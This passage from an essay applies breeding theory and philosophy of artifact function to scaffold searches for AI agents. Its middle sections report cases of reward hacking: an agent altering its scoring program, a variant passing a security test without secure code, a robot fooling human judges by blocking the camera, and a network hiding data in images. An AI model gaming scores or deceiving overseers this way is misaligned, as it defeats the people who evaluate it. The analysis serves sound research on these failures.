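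None of this casts doubt on correlated responses in general, but it shows how easily a plausible explanation can go beyond what the records support. A new behaviour in a team of agents might have come along with a change that raised the score. It might equally have been there all along, spread by chance, or come from something else the operator changed in the same week. The same three criteria work well here. The operator would need logs from before the change, a difference in frequency larger than chance would produce, and a link within individual runs between the behaviour and the effect that raised the score.

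### How much of a winning score is luck

Chance is a bigger problem for operators than for Darwin's breeders, who could accumulate differences too slight for an untrained eye to see. The coding team's gain of six points on 100 tasks has a standard error of about seven points. In such comparisons, the new version will score higher about 78% of the time if the added line truly adds six points, and about 47% of the time if it does nothing. If half of the lines an operator tries add six points and half do nothing, about 62% of those that score higher will be useful, compared with 50% before testing.

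Testing more variants inflates the winner's score more. If ten variants would each solve 45% of tasks in the long run, a score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about five points, and the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore looks about 7.7 points better than it is. The operator has kept one variant and dropped nine, but the winner won by chance. Biologists call the corresponding process drift, which is change through random sampling instead of selection.

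Usually the variants differ in quality and the scores are noisy as well. Breeders have a simple formula for this situation, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed their population's average, and the response *R* is how far their offspring exceed that same average. The heritability *h²* is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. If a farmer breeds from cows that give ten litres more than the herd's average, and heritability is 0.3, the daughters should give about three litres more than that average.

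A copied scaffold has exactly the same text as the original, so only the luck in the original's score fails to carry over. Repeatability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between variants, can therefore replace heritability. This substitution is reasonable because Godfrey-Smith describes a measure of heritability that depends only on how well parents' values predict their offspring's, and assumes nothing about genes.

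Suppose the variants' true success rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise has one of 5. Then

h² = 4² / (4² + 5²) = 16/41 ≈ 0.39.

The observed scores have a standard deviation of √41, or about 6.4 points. If both the true rates and the noise follow bell curves, the best of ten variants has an apparent lead of S ≈ 1.54 × 6.4 ≈ 9.9 points over the average variant. About 3.8 points of that lead should remain on a fresh test. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger tests.

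| Tasks per variant | Noise (points) | Repeatability | Apparent lead of the best of ten | Lead on a fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0.14 | 16.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.39 | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.72 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

The smallest test gives the highest winning score but the least actual improvement. Small tests can still work well early in development, when variants differ a lot. If the variants' true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, repeatability on only 20 tasks would be about 0.76.

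These figures are calculated as if every task were equally uncertain. If an agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, its score on the same set will vary less from run to run. This does not make the set a better guide to how the agent will perform on other tasks.

The breeder's equation can also fail when offspring tend to be worse than their parents. Godfrey-Smith gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals vary in a trait with a heritability of 0.74, and those with more of the trait have more offspring. Yet the next generation is identical to the last, because offspring tend to have less of the trait than their parents, by just enough to cancel the gain. Similarly, if most edits damage a well-tuned prompt, an operator who always builds on the best edited version may only hold the score steady.

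### How operators differ from breeders

The most obvious difference from breeding is that operators write the variations themselves. Darwin says that people can select only among variations that nature has first given them in some slight degree, whereas an operator can decide that the reviewer lists too many faults and write a line to correct that. A few statements of the conditions for selection require variation to be random, but Godfrey-Smith's does not. He argues that selection can act on variation that already tends in a useful direction, although it may then explain less of the result.

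Selection contributes less when the operator has a reason for each change, and how much less depends on how many changes fail. An operator who tests ten reasoned changes and keeps one is relying heavily on the test. If the operator keeps nine, most of the improvement comes from the reasoning.

An operator's reasons for a change compete with selection as an explanation of an effect only when they concern that effect. Suppose the operator limited the reviewer to three faults to save tokens, and the limit happened to protect working code. With respect to protecting code, the change was as undirected as a mutation. Even when the reasons do concern the effect, selection is part of the explanation if the operator would have dropped the change after a bad score.

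Bickhard and Campbell go further and argue that such guidance is itself either luck or the product of earlier selection. The operator may have learned from past failures that long lists of faults lead to needless rewriting. But then those earlier trials selected the operator's belief, and whether any test selected this line is a separate question.

Operators also compare few variants, often just the old version and the new one, which weakens selection but doesn't prevent it. The better of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so with the 100-task test above, the expected real gain is about 1.4 points instead of 3.8. Small numbers also increase the role of chance, as they did with the foxes.

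An operator can use version control to bring back a scaffold that lost months ago, whereas a breeder cannot revive a line of sheep that has died out. But the conditions for selection do not require losers to disappear for good, and seeds can lie dormant for years before they grow. The usual textbook statements of those conditions assume separate generations that replace one another, but Godfrey-Smith points out that most organisms do not live that way. If the operator brings back an old version because it does better on a retest, the rollback makes selection more effective by correcting an earlier mistake caused by noise. A rollback for an unrelated reason, such as a software licence dispute, interrupts selection for the score.

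Finally, operators copy from one another. A developer can paste a useful line from a rival's public repository into an unrelated scaffold, whereas animals inherit only from their parents. The line can spread much faster this way than it could through the success of its original scaffold alone. But copying may eventually leave less variation to select from. Darwin held that without some selection, free interbreeding soon wipes out slight differences between individuals, and scaffolds whose developers all borrow the same lines will also grow alike. If developers borrowed so freely that a new version resembled its predecessor no more than it resembled any other scaffold, whole scaffolds would no longer meet the condition of inheritance. Single lines still could, because each would be a copy of an earlier one.

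## Effects nobody planned in scaffolds kept for their scores

Unplanned effects turn up in scaffolds, as in other programs, when a search keeps whatever scores best. Researchers usually call these effects "emergent" or "surprising", but those words only describe what the researchers expected. Few experiments have collected the evidence needed to explain why an effect survived.

### Sorting the effects

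An effect that appears in a high-scoring variant belongs to one of four classes.

| Class | Did the effect help the variant win? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for | Yes, by improving work on the task | Blocking the effect lowers the score, and the benefit also appears on new tasks |
| Exploitation of the score | Yes, without improving work on the task | Blocking the effect lowers the score, but an independent measure of the task shows no benefit |
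| By-product | No | The effect recurs in repeated runs, and blocking it leaves the score unchanged |
| Noise | No, because there is no stable effect | The effect disappears in repeated runs |

A search also selects for an exploit under Sober's definition, because the exploit causes the higher score. Exploitation is a separate class here because the score was a poor measure of what the people running the search wanted.

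An operator may foresee a by-product, such as a higher computing bill, and fail to foresee the effect that raised the scaffold's score. A report that some behaviour surprised the scaffold's designers therefore doesn't show whether the behaviour raised the score or was a by-product.

### A fall in reward hacking

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a program that applies operator iteration to an agent built to improve code. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the agent's scaffold. The rewritten agent, which always runs on Gemini 3 Flash, then works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed dollar budget for each. The tasks cover machine learning, combinatorial puzzles and the design of other agents' scaffolds.

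While it works on a task, the agent sees only a public score. It then hands in one solution, which AIDE² scores on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores,

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where r₁ to r_T are the private scores on the T tasks. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best grade so far. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's developers had improved by hand over two years got 0.749.

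Srikanth and colleagues then looked for reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. They had agents speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor. The search had not used this kind of task. Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then measured the kernel's speed again in the training of a real model. They counted a hack if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed in training or lost over half of its speedup there.

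The original agent hacked on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate fell to 39% after five accepted rewrites and to 32% in the final agent. The human-made agent also hacked on 39%.

These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the fall from 21 to 12 is about 2.1 standard errors, so noise is an unlikely but possible explanation. The final agent's lead over the human-made agent is only three pairs, or about 0.7 standard errors. Srikanth and colleagues ran the complete search three times but report hacking rates for one lineage, so it is unclear whether the fall would recur.

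The hacking rate is a share of all 38 pairs, so it can be lower just because an agent speeds up fewer kernels and has fewer chances to hack. It also counts results, so it doesn't distinguish a kernel that happens to suit the test from one designed to game it.

If the fall is real, it is a change in a behaviour closely related to something the grade measured. Srikanth and colleagues describe the behaviour as one that the grade never measured, which is true of kernels. But an agent that pursues a high public score with solutions that fail on other data will get a poor private grade, and AIDE² will tend to reject the rewrite that made it behave that way. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent so far on the public score and lost to it on the private one. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since both scores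 are noisy, but a search that selected on public scores might have kept many of those rewrites.

The hidden grade could therefore have selected against hacking indirectly, by favouring agents whose solutions work on unseen data. In that case, the search selected for this general tendency, and the kernel results show it in a new domain. Alternatively, the lower hacking rate may have been a by-product of some other improvement and did not itself improve the grade.

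The final agent contains an instruction that fits the first explanation. Every prompt that asks for code includes a reminder that a private data set, hidden from the model, will determine its score, along with an instruction to prefer robust approaches. The rewriting model had access to the private grades and evidently understood how the grading worked. No person planned the fall in hacking, but the rewriting model wrote a line aimed at roughly this fault.

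Srikanth and colleagues suggest that changes of this sort may explain the fall in hacking, but they do not identify which rewrites caused it. Researchers could check by deleting the instruction from the final agent and repeating both tests several times. If the grade fell and hacking rose, that would support selection. If only hacking rose, the instruction's effect on hacking would be a by-product. Researchers could also run the search again with public scores as the grade, to see whether hacking still declines.

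An operator who has saved the rejected scaffolds can also test the link by running them again. As with the foxes, it should hold among individuals, so variants that hack less should have higher grades.

### What else the search kept

The final agent also has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored high by luck. The rule penalises each leading candidate according to its distance from the group's median. But the penalty leaves the candidates in the same order, and when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, it had never changed the agent's choice. The rule has an intended function, if a rewriting model can intend things, but no effect that could explain why it is still there, so it must have survived either by luck or because of other changes in the same rewrite.

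Some of the seven accepted rewrites may well have scored higher by luck. The seven gained just under 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, and the search had 99 chances to benefit from that variation.

However, the lineage as a whole did improve. On programming-contest problems outside the search, the average score rose from 1,536 to 1,790, with standard errors of 33 and 9. The lineage also improved a lot on a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. Both of the later agents found the same family of changes in every run of that task, while the original agent and the human-made one each found something comparable at most once. AIDE² never tested a rewrite on weather forecasting, so success there can't explain why it kept any of them.

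Shorter prompts are a better candidate. The original agent put its whole history into each prompt, while the final agent used a compact summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. With a fixed budget, shorter prompts allow more attempts, so they could well have raised the grade. But Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components drive the agent's performance. Restoring the long prompts and changing nothing else would test whether prompt length matters.

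One change is hard to classify. The private scoring script for one task crashed on all test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the search repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. Yet the patch could raise the grade without making the agent better at research, because a solution that failed one case would no longer lose credit for the rest. If that is why the patch survived, the search favoured a change to the scoring. The change happened to make the scoring more accurate, but a patch that made it less accurate could also have raised the grade.

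### High scores that did not carry over

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, searched for scaffolds that produce working code that resists attack. On their benchmark, SecRepoBench, a solution has to pass functional tests and withstand a known attack. They used 30 tasks for the search and held back another 60 to test the winning scaffolds. Half of those 60 involved types of crash that did not occur in the search.

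One variant had a perfect score on the search tasks, where the original scaffold produced working, secure code only 46.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues read the variant's runs and found that its code was not secure. They had protected the files that define the scoring, so the variant had not tampered with them. It had exploited the security test by passing it without writing secure code. This conclusion rests on their reading of the runs, since they report no score for the variant on the other 60 tasks.

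It is less clear that selection produced the exploit. This search accepted any variant whose functional pass rate did not fall, whatever its security score. The rewriting model could read the grader's raw error messages, so it may have made changes that removed the security errors it saw, which the search accepted because the code still passed its functional tests. The false security score would then have come from how the model wrote variants, not from how the search chose between them, unless the security score also helped decide the final winner.

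Yu and colleagues also ran a search with the protections deliberately removed. The agent altered the scoring program, and every score rose to 100%.

For less obvious cases, they propose a measure of how far a change fits only the search tasks:

gap = (gain on the search tasks) − (gain on held-out tasks).

A change that improves the scaffold in general should have a gap near zero, while one that fits only the search tasks has a positive gap and no gain elsewhere. They designed this measure for single edits, but it also works for whole searches. The table shows the gap for their results on SecRepoBench, scored by the percentage of tasks where the code was both working and secure. Meta-Harness is an existing program that rewrites a scaffold as a single block.

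| Search program | Gain on search tasks | Gain on held-out tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, scored on functionality only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Meta-Harness, scored on both aims | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, scored on both aims | 13.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 30.0 | 33.3 | −3.3 |

Luck also inflates a winning score, so a large gap between the search tasks and other tasks does not by itself prove exploitation. Rerunning the winning scaffold on the search tasks would separate the two explanations. If its score drops, the original lead was partly luck. If its score stays high on the search tasks and is low only on others, the scaffold fits those particular tasks.

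Yu and colleagues repeatedly found Darwin Gödel Machine variants with built-in assumptions about the 30 search tasks, such as that every fault would be of one particular type. These assumptions were right often enough for the search to accept the variants. Such a scaffold does solve some of the search tasks, so whether it is exploiting the score depends on whether the operator wanted more than those tasks solved.

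The same experiments can be used to test for by-products, because some of the searches scored functionality alone. A change in security could not help a variant win those searches, so any such change was a by-product or noise. Meta-Harness searches of this kind on SecRepoBench and a second benchmark gave six comparisons with the original scaffold. Security was higher in three and lower in three, by 3 to 7 points, which looks like noise.

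The reverse experiment had a more consistent result. When Meta-Harness searched for security alone, functionality was unchanged in one comparison and fell by between 3.5 and 13.3 points in the other five. The drop is plausibly a by-product of that search, because a scaffold can improve security by refusing behaviour that the program needs to work. But the six comparisons come from searches on only two benchmarks, and in a separate experiment on the search tasks, accepting changes that reduced security violations went with a 3.3-point rise in functionality.

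### Surprises in other kinds of search

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers who worked with them. Researchers gave new first-hand accounts of 16 of these. Because the collection includes only surprises, it can't show how common they are. Many of the cases involve reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually adjusts a model's behaviour in response to rewards, whereas an operator chooses between finished variants.

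In a case much closer to breeding, published in 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. They left out capacitors, which such circuits normally need for timing, to force the search to find an unusual solution. Circuits scored higher for producing any measurable output, coming close to the target frequency and holding it steadily. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that it was not oscillating stably. It was working as a radio receiver, using parts of the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These waves were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn the high score.

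The circuit won because it picked up radio waves, which nobody had foreseen. This was an exploit, since the researchers wanted a circuit that generated its own signal. The search assembled circuits without any understanding of radio, so the effect can't be attributed to a designer's plan instead of selection. This makes it stronger evidence for the breeding view than anything in AIDE², where a language model wrote each change and could generate reasons for it.

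A rising score can hide an exploit for some time. The computer scientist Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in training agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. At first the researchers, like the blind operator, relied on the rewards, which were rising, and training seemed to be going well. When they watched the agents, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in software, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought the battles.

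Watching the system doesn't always help, because the system may exploit the observer's judgement. In another case, people judged from video clips whether a robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. An operator who keeps a prompt because the agent's reports read well could be misled in the same way.

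Some surprising behaviour can be explained without selection. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, negotiated alliances with other players in ordinary language. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop it, noticed that Cicero tended to go silent when it was about to act against another player. He explained that one part of the program proposed messages that were honest about Cicero's plans, and another blocked messages that would put it at a disadvantage. When every honest message was disadvantageous, Cicero sent nothing, even though both parts were working as intended. The silence may have helped Cicero win, but nothing in Zijlstra's account suggests that anyone kept the design because of it.

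### Habits and divisions of labour between agents

There is little evidence that score-based search produces habits between agents that nobody specified, and the better examples come from trained models, not scaffolds. One comes from PAIRED, a method that trains three agents together. An "adversary" sets challenges for two learners, and its reward grows the further one learner, its partner, outperforms the other. This was meant to make the adversary find challenges that were difficult but possible. In a robotics experiment, the adversary instead seemed to tell the learners apart, and it applied much stronger forces to the one it was supposed to challenge than to its partner.

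The researchers had set up the three roles and the shared reward, but had not planned this favouritism. It looks like exploitation, because it widened the score difference that earned the adversary and its partner their reward. However, Dharna and colleagues note that the researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the two learners apart.

Parts of a single system can also learn to pass hidden information to each other. CycleGAN trains one network to turn, for example, aerial photographs into maps, and another to turn the maps back into photographs. Training penalises the system when the final photograph differs from the original. The first network learned to hide details of the photograph in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see, and the second learned to read them. In one example, dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph although the map looked plain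 grey there. Nobody specified this code, which persisted because it reduced the penalty. It did not require the understanding of maps that the researchers wanted.

In scaffold search, a language model explicitly wrote most of the closest examples. The final agent in AIDE² divides its attempts among five strategies, including a conservative one, an aggressive rewrite and a simple, robust one. It mostly favours strategies that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy. The rewriting model, not a person, specified this division in code that anyone can read. The division is also among one agent's methods rather than among several agents.

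Harmony Harness comes closer to a division of labour that nobody wrote down. For each task, a language model in the scaffold chooses steps from a menu and arranges them into a plan. On 28 tasks, one scaffold produced plans with seven different structures. The most common structure, used for 39% of the tasks, ran a build check, an interface check and a security audit in parallel, then passed the results to a single repair step. Harder tasks got extra steps that ran only if an earlier check failed.

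Yu and colleagues compared this planning with a fixed sequence of five steps in the same evolved scaffold. Planning raised the share of tasks with working and secure code by 10.7 points and used about 8% more tokens. This supports the view that planning as a whole helps. But people designed the planning system, and the model generated each plan after receiving the task. The comparison doesn't show that the search selected the habit of running three checks side by side over other ways of dividing the work. To show that, Yu and colleagues would need to test planners with different habits and have a record showing that the search used their scores to choose which planner to keep.

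## What gives a made thing its function

Even if Yu and colleagues had shown that their search favoured planners that run three checks side by side, philosophers would disagree about whether this trait had a function. Many philosophers identify the function of an organism's trait with the effect it was selected for. Made things are harder because their makers also intend effects, and an effect can be intended without having been selected for, or the reverse.

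Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* lists what a good theory of function should do. It should separate a thing's functions from its other effects, such as the noise of a laptop fan. It should allow for malfunction, so that a broken fan still has the function of cooling. It should also let a thing's function help explain why the thing exists. For artifacts but not organisms, Artiga adds that the theory should allow the first example of a new kind to have a function, and should allow a thing to have a function that nothing of its kind has ever performed.

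Causal roles do badly on this list. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton (2020) repeats Wright's example of a nut that comes loose in an engine and happens to land where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. Correcting the valve is now the nut's causal role in the engine, but it is not the nut's function. In all three versions of the coding example, protecting working code is a causal role of the reviewer's line, because it is part of how the team solves its tasks. The theorists disagree about whether it is also the line's function.

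### The maker's intention

The most familiar theory is that an artifact's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. Even Karen Neander, who helped develop the selected-effects theory of biological functions, accepts this for artifacts. In a 1991 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says it is enough that the designer "believes or hopes" the artifact will have an effect and selects it for that purpose. A woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function.

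Amie Thomasson applies a similar idea to kinds of artifact. According to Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Thomasson holds that a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if it results from a largely successful intention to make something of that kind. An inventor has no earlier examples to match, so she decides what the new kind is. She can fail to build the thing but can't be wrong about what would count as one, just as parents can't be wrong about the name they give their child.

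Inventions are the best argument for this theory. The first zip was for joining two edges of cloth before anyone had copied it, and that would have been its function even if it had jammed. At that point, only the inventor's plan could determine what it was supposed to do.

Cases in which users ignore the maker are harder. Koslicki borrows one from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. Suppose the inventor of the carabiner, the metal clip that climbers use, meant it as a knuckleduster, but everyone since has used it to connect ropes. It would be odd to insist that its function is still to be a knuckleduster. One reply, which Simon Evnine has developed, is that people who deliberately establish a new use have made a new kind of artifact in the old shape, so their intentions count as a maker's. The recognised version is a little like this, because the operator finds a new use for an existing line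 and keeps it for that use. But the reply doesn't help with the blind version, in which nobody has any intention about working code.

A defender could also describe the maker's intention more broadly. If Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as a hearing aid, perhaps he really intended a device that turns sound into electrical signals, a description that also covers long-distance calls. Koslicki objects that this misdescribes what Bell was trying to do. The blind operator's intention really was broad. The operator wanted only a higher score, so raising the score is an intended function of the line. But a person can intend an end without intending whatever means turns out to achieve it. Someone who takes a pill for a headache intends to stop the pain but doesn't intend to block an enzyme they have never heard of.

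Koslicki also doubts that users have the final say. Suppose someone invents amulets to ward off evil spirits and others adopt them for the same purpose. Since there are no evil spirits, both the inventor and the users are wrong about what amulets can do, and Koslicki suggests we might do better to class them as jewellery. Her conclusion that theorists give people's attitudes too much authority weakens the intention theory, but it doesn't specifically favour selection, because someone could classify things by what they actually do and ignore their history.

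### A history of selection

Graham, in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, defines a function that comes from selection. A particular thing *t* of type *T* has the function of producing an effect *F* if and only if:

1. *t* is a copy of earlier things of type *T*;
2. those earlier things produced *F*;
3. selection favoured *T* because they produced *F*;
4. this selection happened in the recent past.

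Graham takes the last condition from Godfrey-Smith. This condition explains why the human appendix, which once helped with digestion, no longer has that function. The definition allows any form of copying, so it also covers artifacts. For example, a manufacturer may keep producing a belt buckle because it is a cheap way to hold trousers up.

The reviewer's line meets all four conditions. Every time the team runs, the scaffold sends the reviewer a copy of the line. The copies sent during the test caused the coder to leave working code alone, which raised the score, and the operator kept the line because the score had risen. Later runs use copies of the same text. None of the conditions depends on what the operator believed, so protecting working code is a function of the line even in the blind version.

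The line can also lose its function. If the operator switches to a newer model that leaves working code alone without being told to, the line no longer has that effect, and after a while it loses that function, though it is still in the prompt.

On Graham's account, the conditions under which selection took place are the normal conditions for performing the function. For a line in a prompt, these include the model and the kinds of task used in testing. A line that fails with a very different model hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, just as an eye hasn't malfunctioned when it sees nothing in total darkness.

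Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book did much to establish this approach, distinguishes two ways of getting a function. A thing has a *direct proper function* if people or natural processes reproduced its ancestors because those ancestors had a certain effect. It has a *derived proper function* if it comes from something whose function is to produce things for a purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's favourite example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever had before. The shade has no history, but it is for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it evolved to match the animal to its surroundings. Human intentions also have an evolved function, which is to produce whatever achieves their purpose. So a can opener that works in a completely new way is for opening cans, because it was made with that intention.

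In the blind version, the operator's intention gives the line the derived function of raising the score, while the test and the copying that followed give it the direct function of protecting working code. In the intended version, protecting working code is a derived function from the day the operator writes the line, and becomes a direct function after the test.

A common worry about selection is that it can favour terrible things. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines a tyrant who alters some of his victims so that their eyes hurt and show only a green blur. For generations, the tyrant's followers kill members of the group who lack the alteration. A selection theory then seems to imply that the eyes of the survivors' descendants are for causing pain. Graham replies that Plantinga, who thinks functions come from designers, must accept much the same result, since the tyrant redesigned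 the eyes. Graham also argues that an organ can gain a new function that conflicts with its old one, so the altered eyes may do what the tyrant's selection favoured but are still broken as organs of sight.

This matters for scaffolds because searches also favour exploits. If the predecessors of Bird and Layzell's radio circuit were selected because they picked up radio waves, then picking up radio waves was the circuit's function, even though the circuit failed to oscillate as its designers intended. Calling this a function doesn't imply that it is desirable.

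### Preston's case against designers' intentions

Beth Preston accepts Millikan's direct proper functions but rejects the derived ones, which reintroduce intentions. She also allows artifacts to have causal roles, which she calls *system functions*. For example, a plate whose proper function is to hold food has the system function of catching water when it sits under a potted plant.

One of Preston's main arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people form the intention to make plates only where there are already plates, and the intention to put a plate under a pot only where there are both plates and potted plants. A society reproduces its purposes along with its artifacts, so it makes little sense to ask which came first. According to Koslicki, Preston also rejects the usual picture of making, in which a designer finishes a plan and somebody then carries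 it out. Preston thinks most human action is improvised and collaborative.

Preston also doubts that a designer's intention really differs from a user's. If someone who always scrubs pots with a fork doesn't change what forks are for, it is unclear why a designer's intention should have more influence over their function.

Operators do work roughly as Preston describes, improvising between tests and borrowing from one another's prompts. But an operator who learned elsewhere to distrust long lists of faults can still write this line for a particular purpose. An intention can explain what someone did even if it has a social origin.

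Preston's account doesn't depend on the operator's beliefs, so her verdict is the same for all three versions. Protecting working code is a system function of the line as soon as the line has that effect, and it becomes a proper function once operators reproduce the line because of that effect.

### Plans for use

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas combine intentions, causal roles and history in what they call the ICE theory. Its central idea is the use plan, a series of actions that someone takes to reach a goal, such as filling a coffee machine with water, adding grounds and switching it on. In their 2009 statement of the theory, Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, set out when someone is justified in calling a capacity of a thing its function. In simplified form, the person must meet three conditions:

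- **Intention:** the person believes that the thing has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
- **Causal role:** the person can justify these beliefs.
- **Evolution:** the person has passed the plan and these beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

The theory counts carrying people as a car's function, but not making noise or pollution, because only carrying people has a part in the plan. It also allows for designers' mistakes. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction by saying that a socially accepted way of using a thing may not work.

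The definition was written for physical and chemical capacities, so it has to be loosened somewhat to fit a line of text. The intended version then meets the definition if the operator tells somebody what the line is for. The recognised version also meets it if the operator does this after reading the logs. The blind version fails the first condition because nobody believes that the line protects working code.

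The condition about passing on the plan gives an odd result for a lone operator who knows why a line is there but never tells anyone. Such cases may be common, since developers document few prompt changes in their commit messages. The ICE theory is also about when people are entitled to ascribe a function, so it is a good account of how engineers and users talk about artifacts but a poor tool for finding a function that nobody has noticed.

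### Living artifacts

Eaton thinks that dogs, crops and other domesticated organisms show how selection can give an artifact its function. She calls them "bio-artifacts" because people have partly shaped them by selective breeding. Her example is the Basset Hound, whose long ears reduce air flow and make infections more likely. Hunters used Bassets to track small game, and Eaton says that breeders selected the long ears because they trap scent. Few people in the United States now hunt with Bassets, but breeders there still maintain the long ears because they make the dogs cute, so the ears' function has changed.

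Eaton thinks the case of dogs extends easily to ordinary artifacts. Forks vary slightly, and people copy the ones that suit their needs. Early forks had two widely spaced prongs for carving and serving, and forks with three and then four tines developed from them because they were better for carrying food to the mouth. Eaton thinks planning the variations only speeds up the process, and she accepts that artifacts don't reproduce by themselves and have no genes.

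She also cites accidents as evidence against the intention theory. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and the ice lolly from a drink that someone left outside on a freezing night with a stick in it. Edison expected people to use his phonograph to take dictation and record the last words of the dying, and music was almost an afterthought. Listeners wanted music, and manufacturers kept the changes that made phonographs better at playing it.

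These cases show that the original maker's intention doesn't settle a thing's function, but they don't show that a thing can have a function nobody has in mind. Somebody noticed that the frozen drink was good to eat, and people bought phonographs to play music. All of these cases resemble the recognised version of the coding example.

The Basset's ears may be closer to the blind version. Breeders could keep the hounds that tracked best without knowing how the ears helped. If the ears spread because they trapped scent, then on Eaton's theory trapping scent was their function, whatever the breeders believed.

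A defender of the design view can object that the line, unlike a dog's ear, had an author. But in the blind version, the operator did not write it to protect working code.

### One kind of function or several

Graham thinks that design and selection are two separate sources of function, and that either can apply to an organism or an artifact. A designer can redesign an organism by altering its genes, and people can select artifacts. With either source, functions are distinct from accidental effects and can change or conflict, but the two sources differ in reliability. Earlier examples performed a selected function, so a thing with that function should usually perform it under normal conditions. An intended function carries no such guarantee, as many failed inventions show.

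Around 1900, the French philosopher Edmond Goblot proposed that everything with a purpose results from a choice between possibilities. In his view, this choice happens through trial in natural selection, whereas a designer can make it more quickly by comparing the possibilities in thought. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, credits him with an early version of the selected-effects theory, but argues that treating design as a kind of selection doesn't work.

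Garson's example is the spiral corkscrew that Samuel Henshall invented in 1795. It was for opening wine bottles before any such corkscrew had opened one. Henshall chose his design because of an advantage he expected it to have, whereas natural selection favours a trait because of an advantage it has already had. Goblot's phrase "the appearance of an advantage" covers both, and Garson thinks it hides the difference.

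The objection is convincing for Henshall's corkscrew and for a line that an operator has just written. It doesn't apply to a line that has passed a test, because by then the coder has actually left working code alone and the score has risen. Operator iteration can therefore include both of Goblot's processes, with the operator first imagining what a change will do and then trying it.

It isn't clear what Garson should say about the blind version. He requires a selected effect to have something like an actual history in which things were reproduced or retained at different rates because of that effect, and the line has such a history. But he also says that artifacts get their functions from a relationship with someone's mental states, and nobody has thought about what the line does to working code. His examples of artifacts are new inventions, which don't raise this conflict. He recommends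 that philosophers stop looking for one theory of both biological and artifact functions.

Longy disagrees. In *Artifacts and organisms*, she argues that a function is objective if it comes from selection, in organisms and artifacts alike, but not if it comes from the content of somebody's intention. She rejects a theory that simply accepts both kinds of function for artifacts. Since neither selection nor intention alone covers every artifact, she concludes that philosophers need a new theory based on causal history, and she outlines one for both organisms and artifacts. People are usually more confident about intended functions, but her point about objectivity reverses that order. The effect of the blind operator's line is on record in past tests, even if nobody has looked, while the function of an untested line depends on what its author was thinking.

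Artiga also wants a single theory, but one that lets functions come in degrees. An effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if people have reproduced artifacts of that type partly because of the effect, and someone in control designs, makes or intends to use this particular artifact to produce it. The intended version meets both conditions once the operator has tested and kept the line. The blind version meets only the first, so it is a marginal case at best.

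Artiga argues that pure intention theories cannot explain unnoticed functions. For example, a totem pole might have the function of strengthening a group's identity even though nobody in the group intends this.

### New things and things that never work

A new prototype has an intention behind it but no history. For a scaffold, this stage may last only the few minutes between the operator writing a line and first testing it. Neander, Thomasson, Millikan and Graham can all say that a newly written line already has its intended function. Preston says that a prototype has a system function if it works and no function if it doesn't. Koslicki objects that a failed can opener would then have no function, and nothing to make it a can opener rather than something else. This objection is serious for the can opener but matters less for a line in a prompt, which is still an instruction even if it is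 useless.

The prototype problem is a good reason not to require a history for every function, but it is no reason to deny a function to the blind operator's line, which has a history. A theory that accepts either history or design as a source of function can handle both of these opposite cases.

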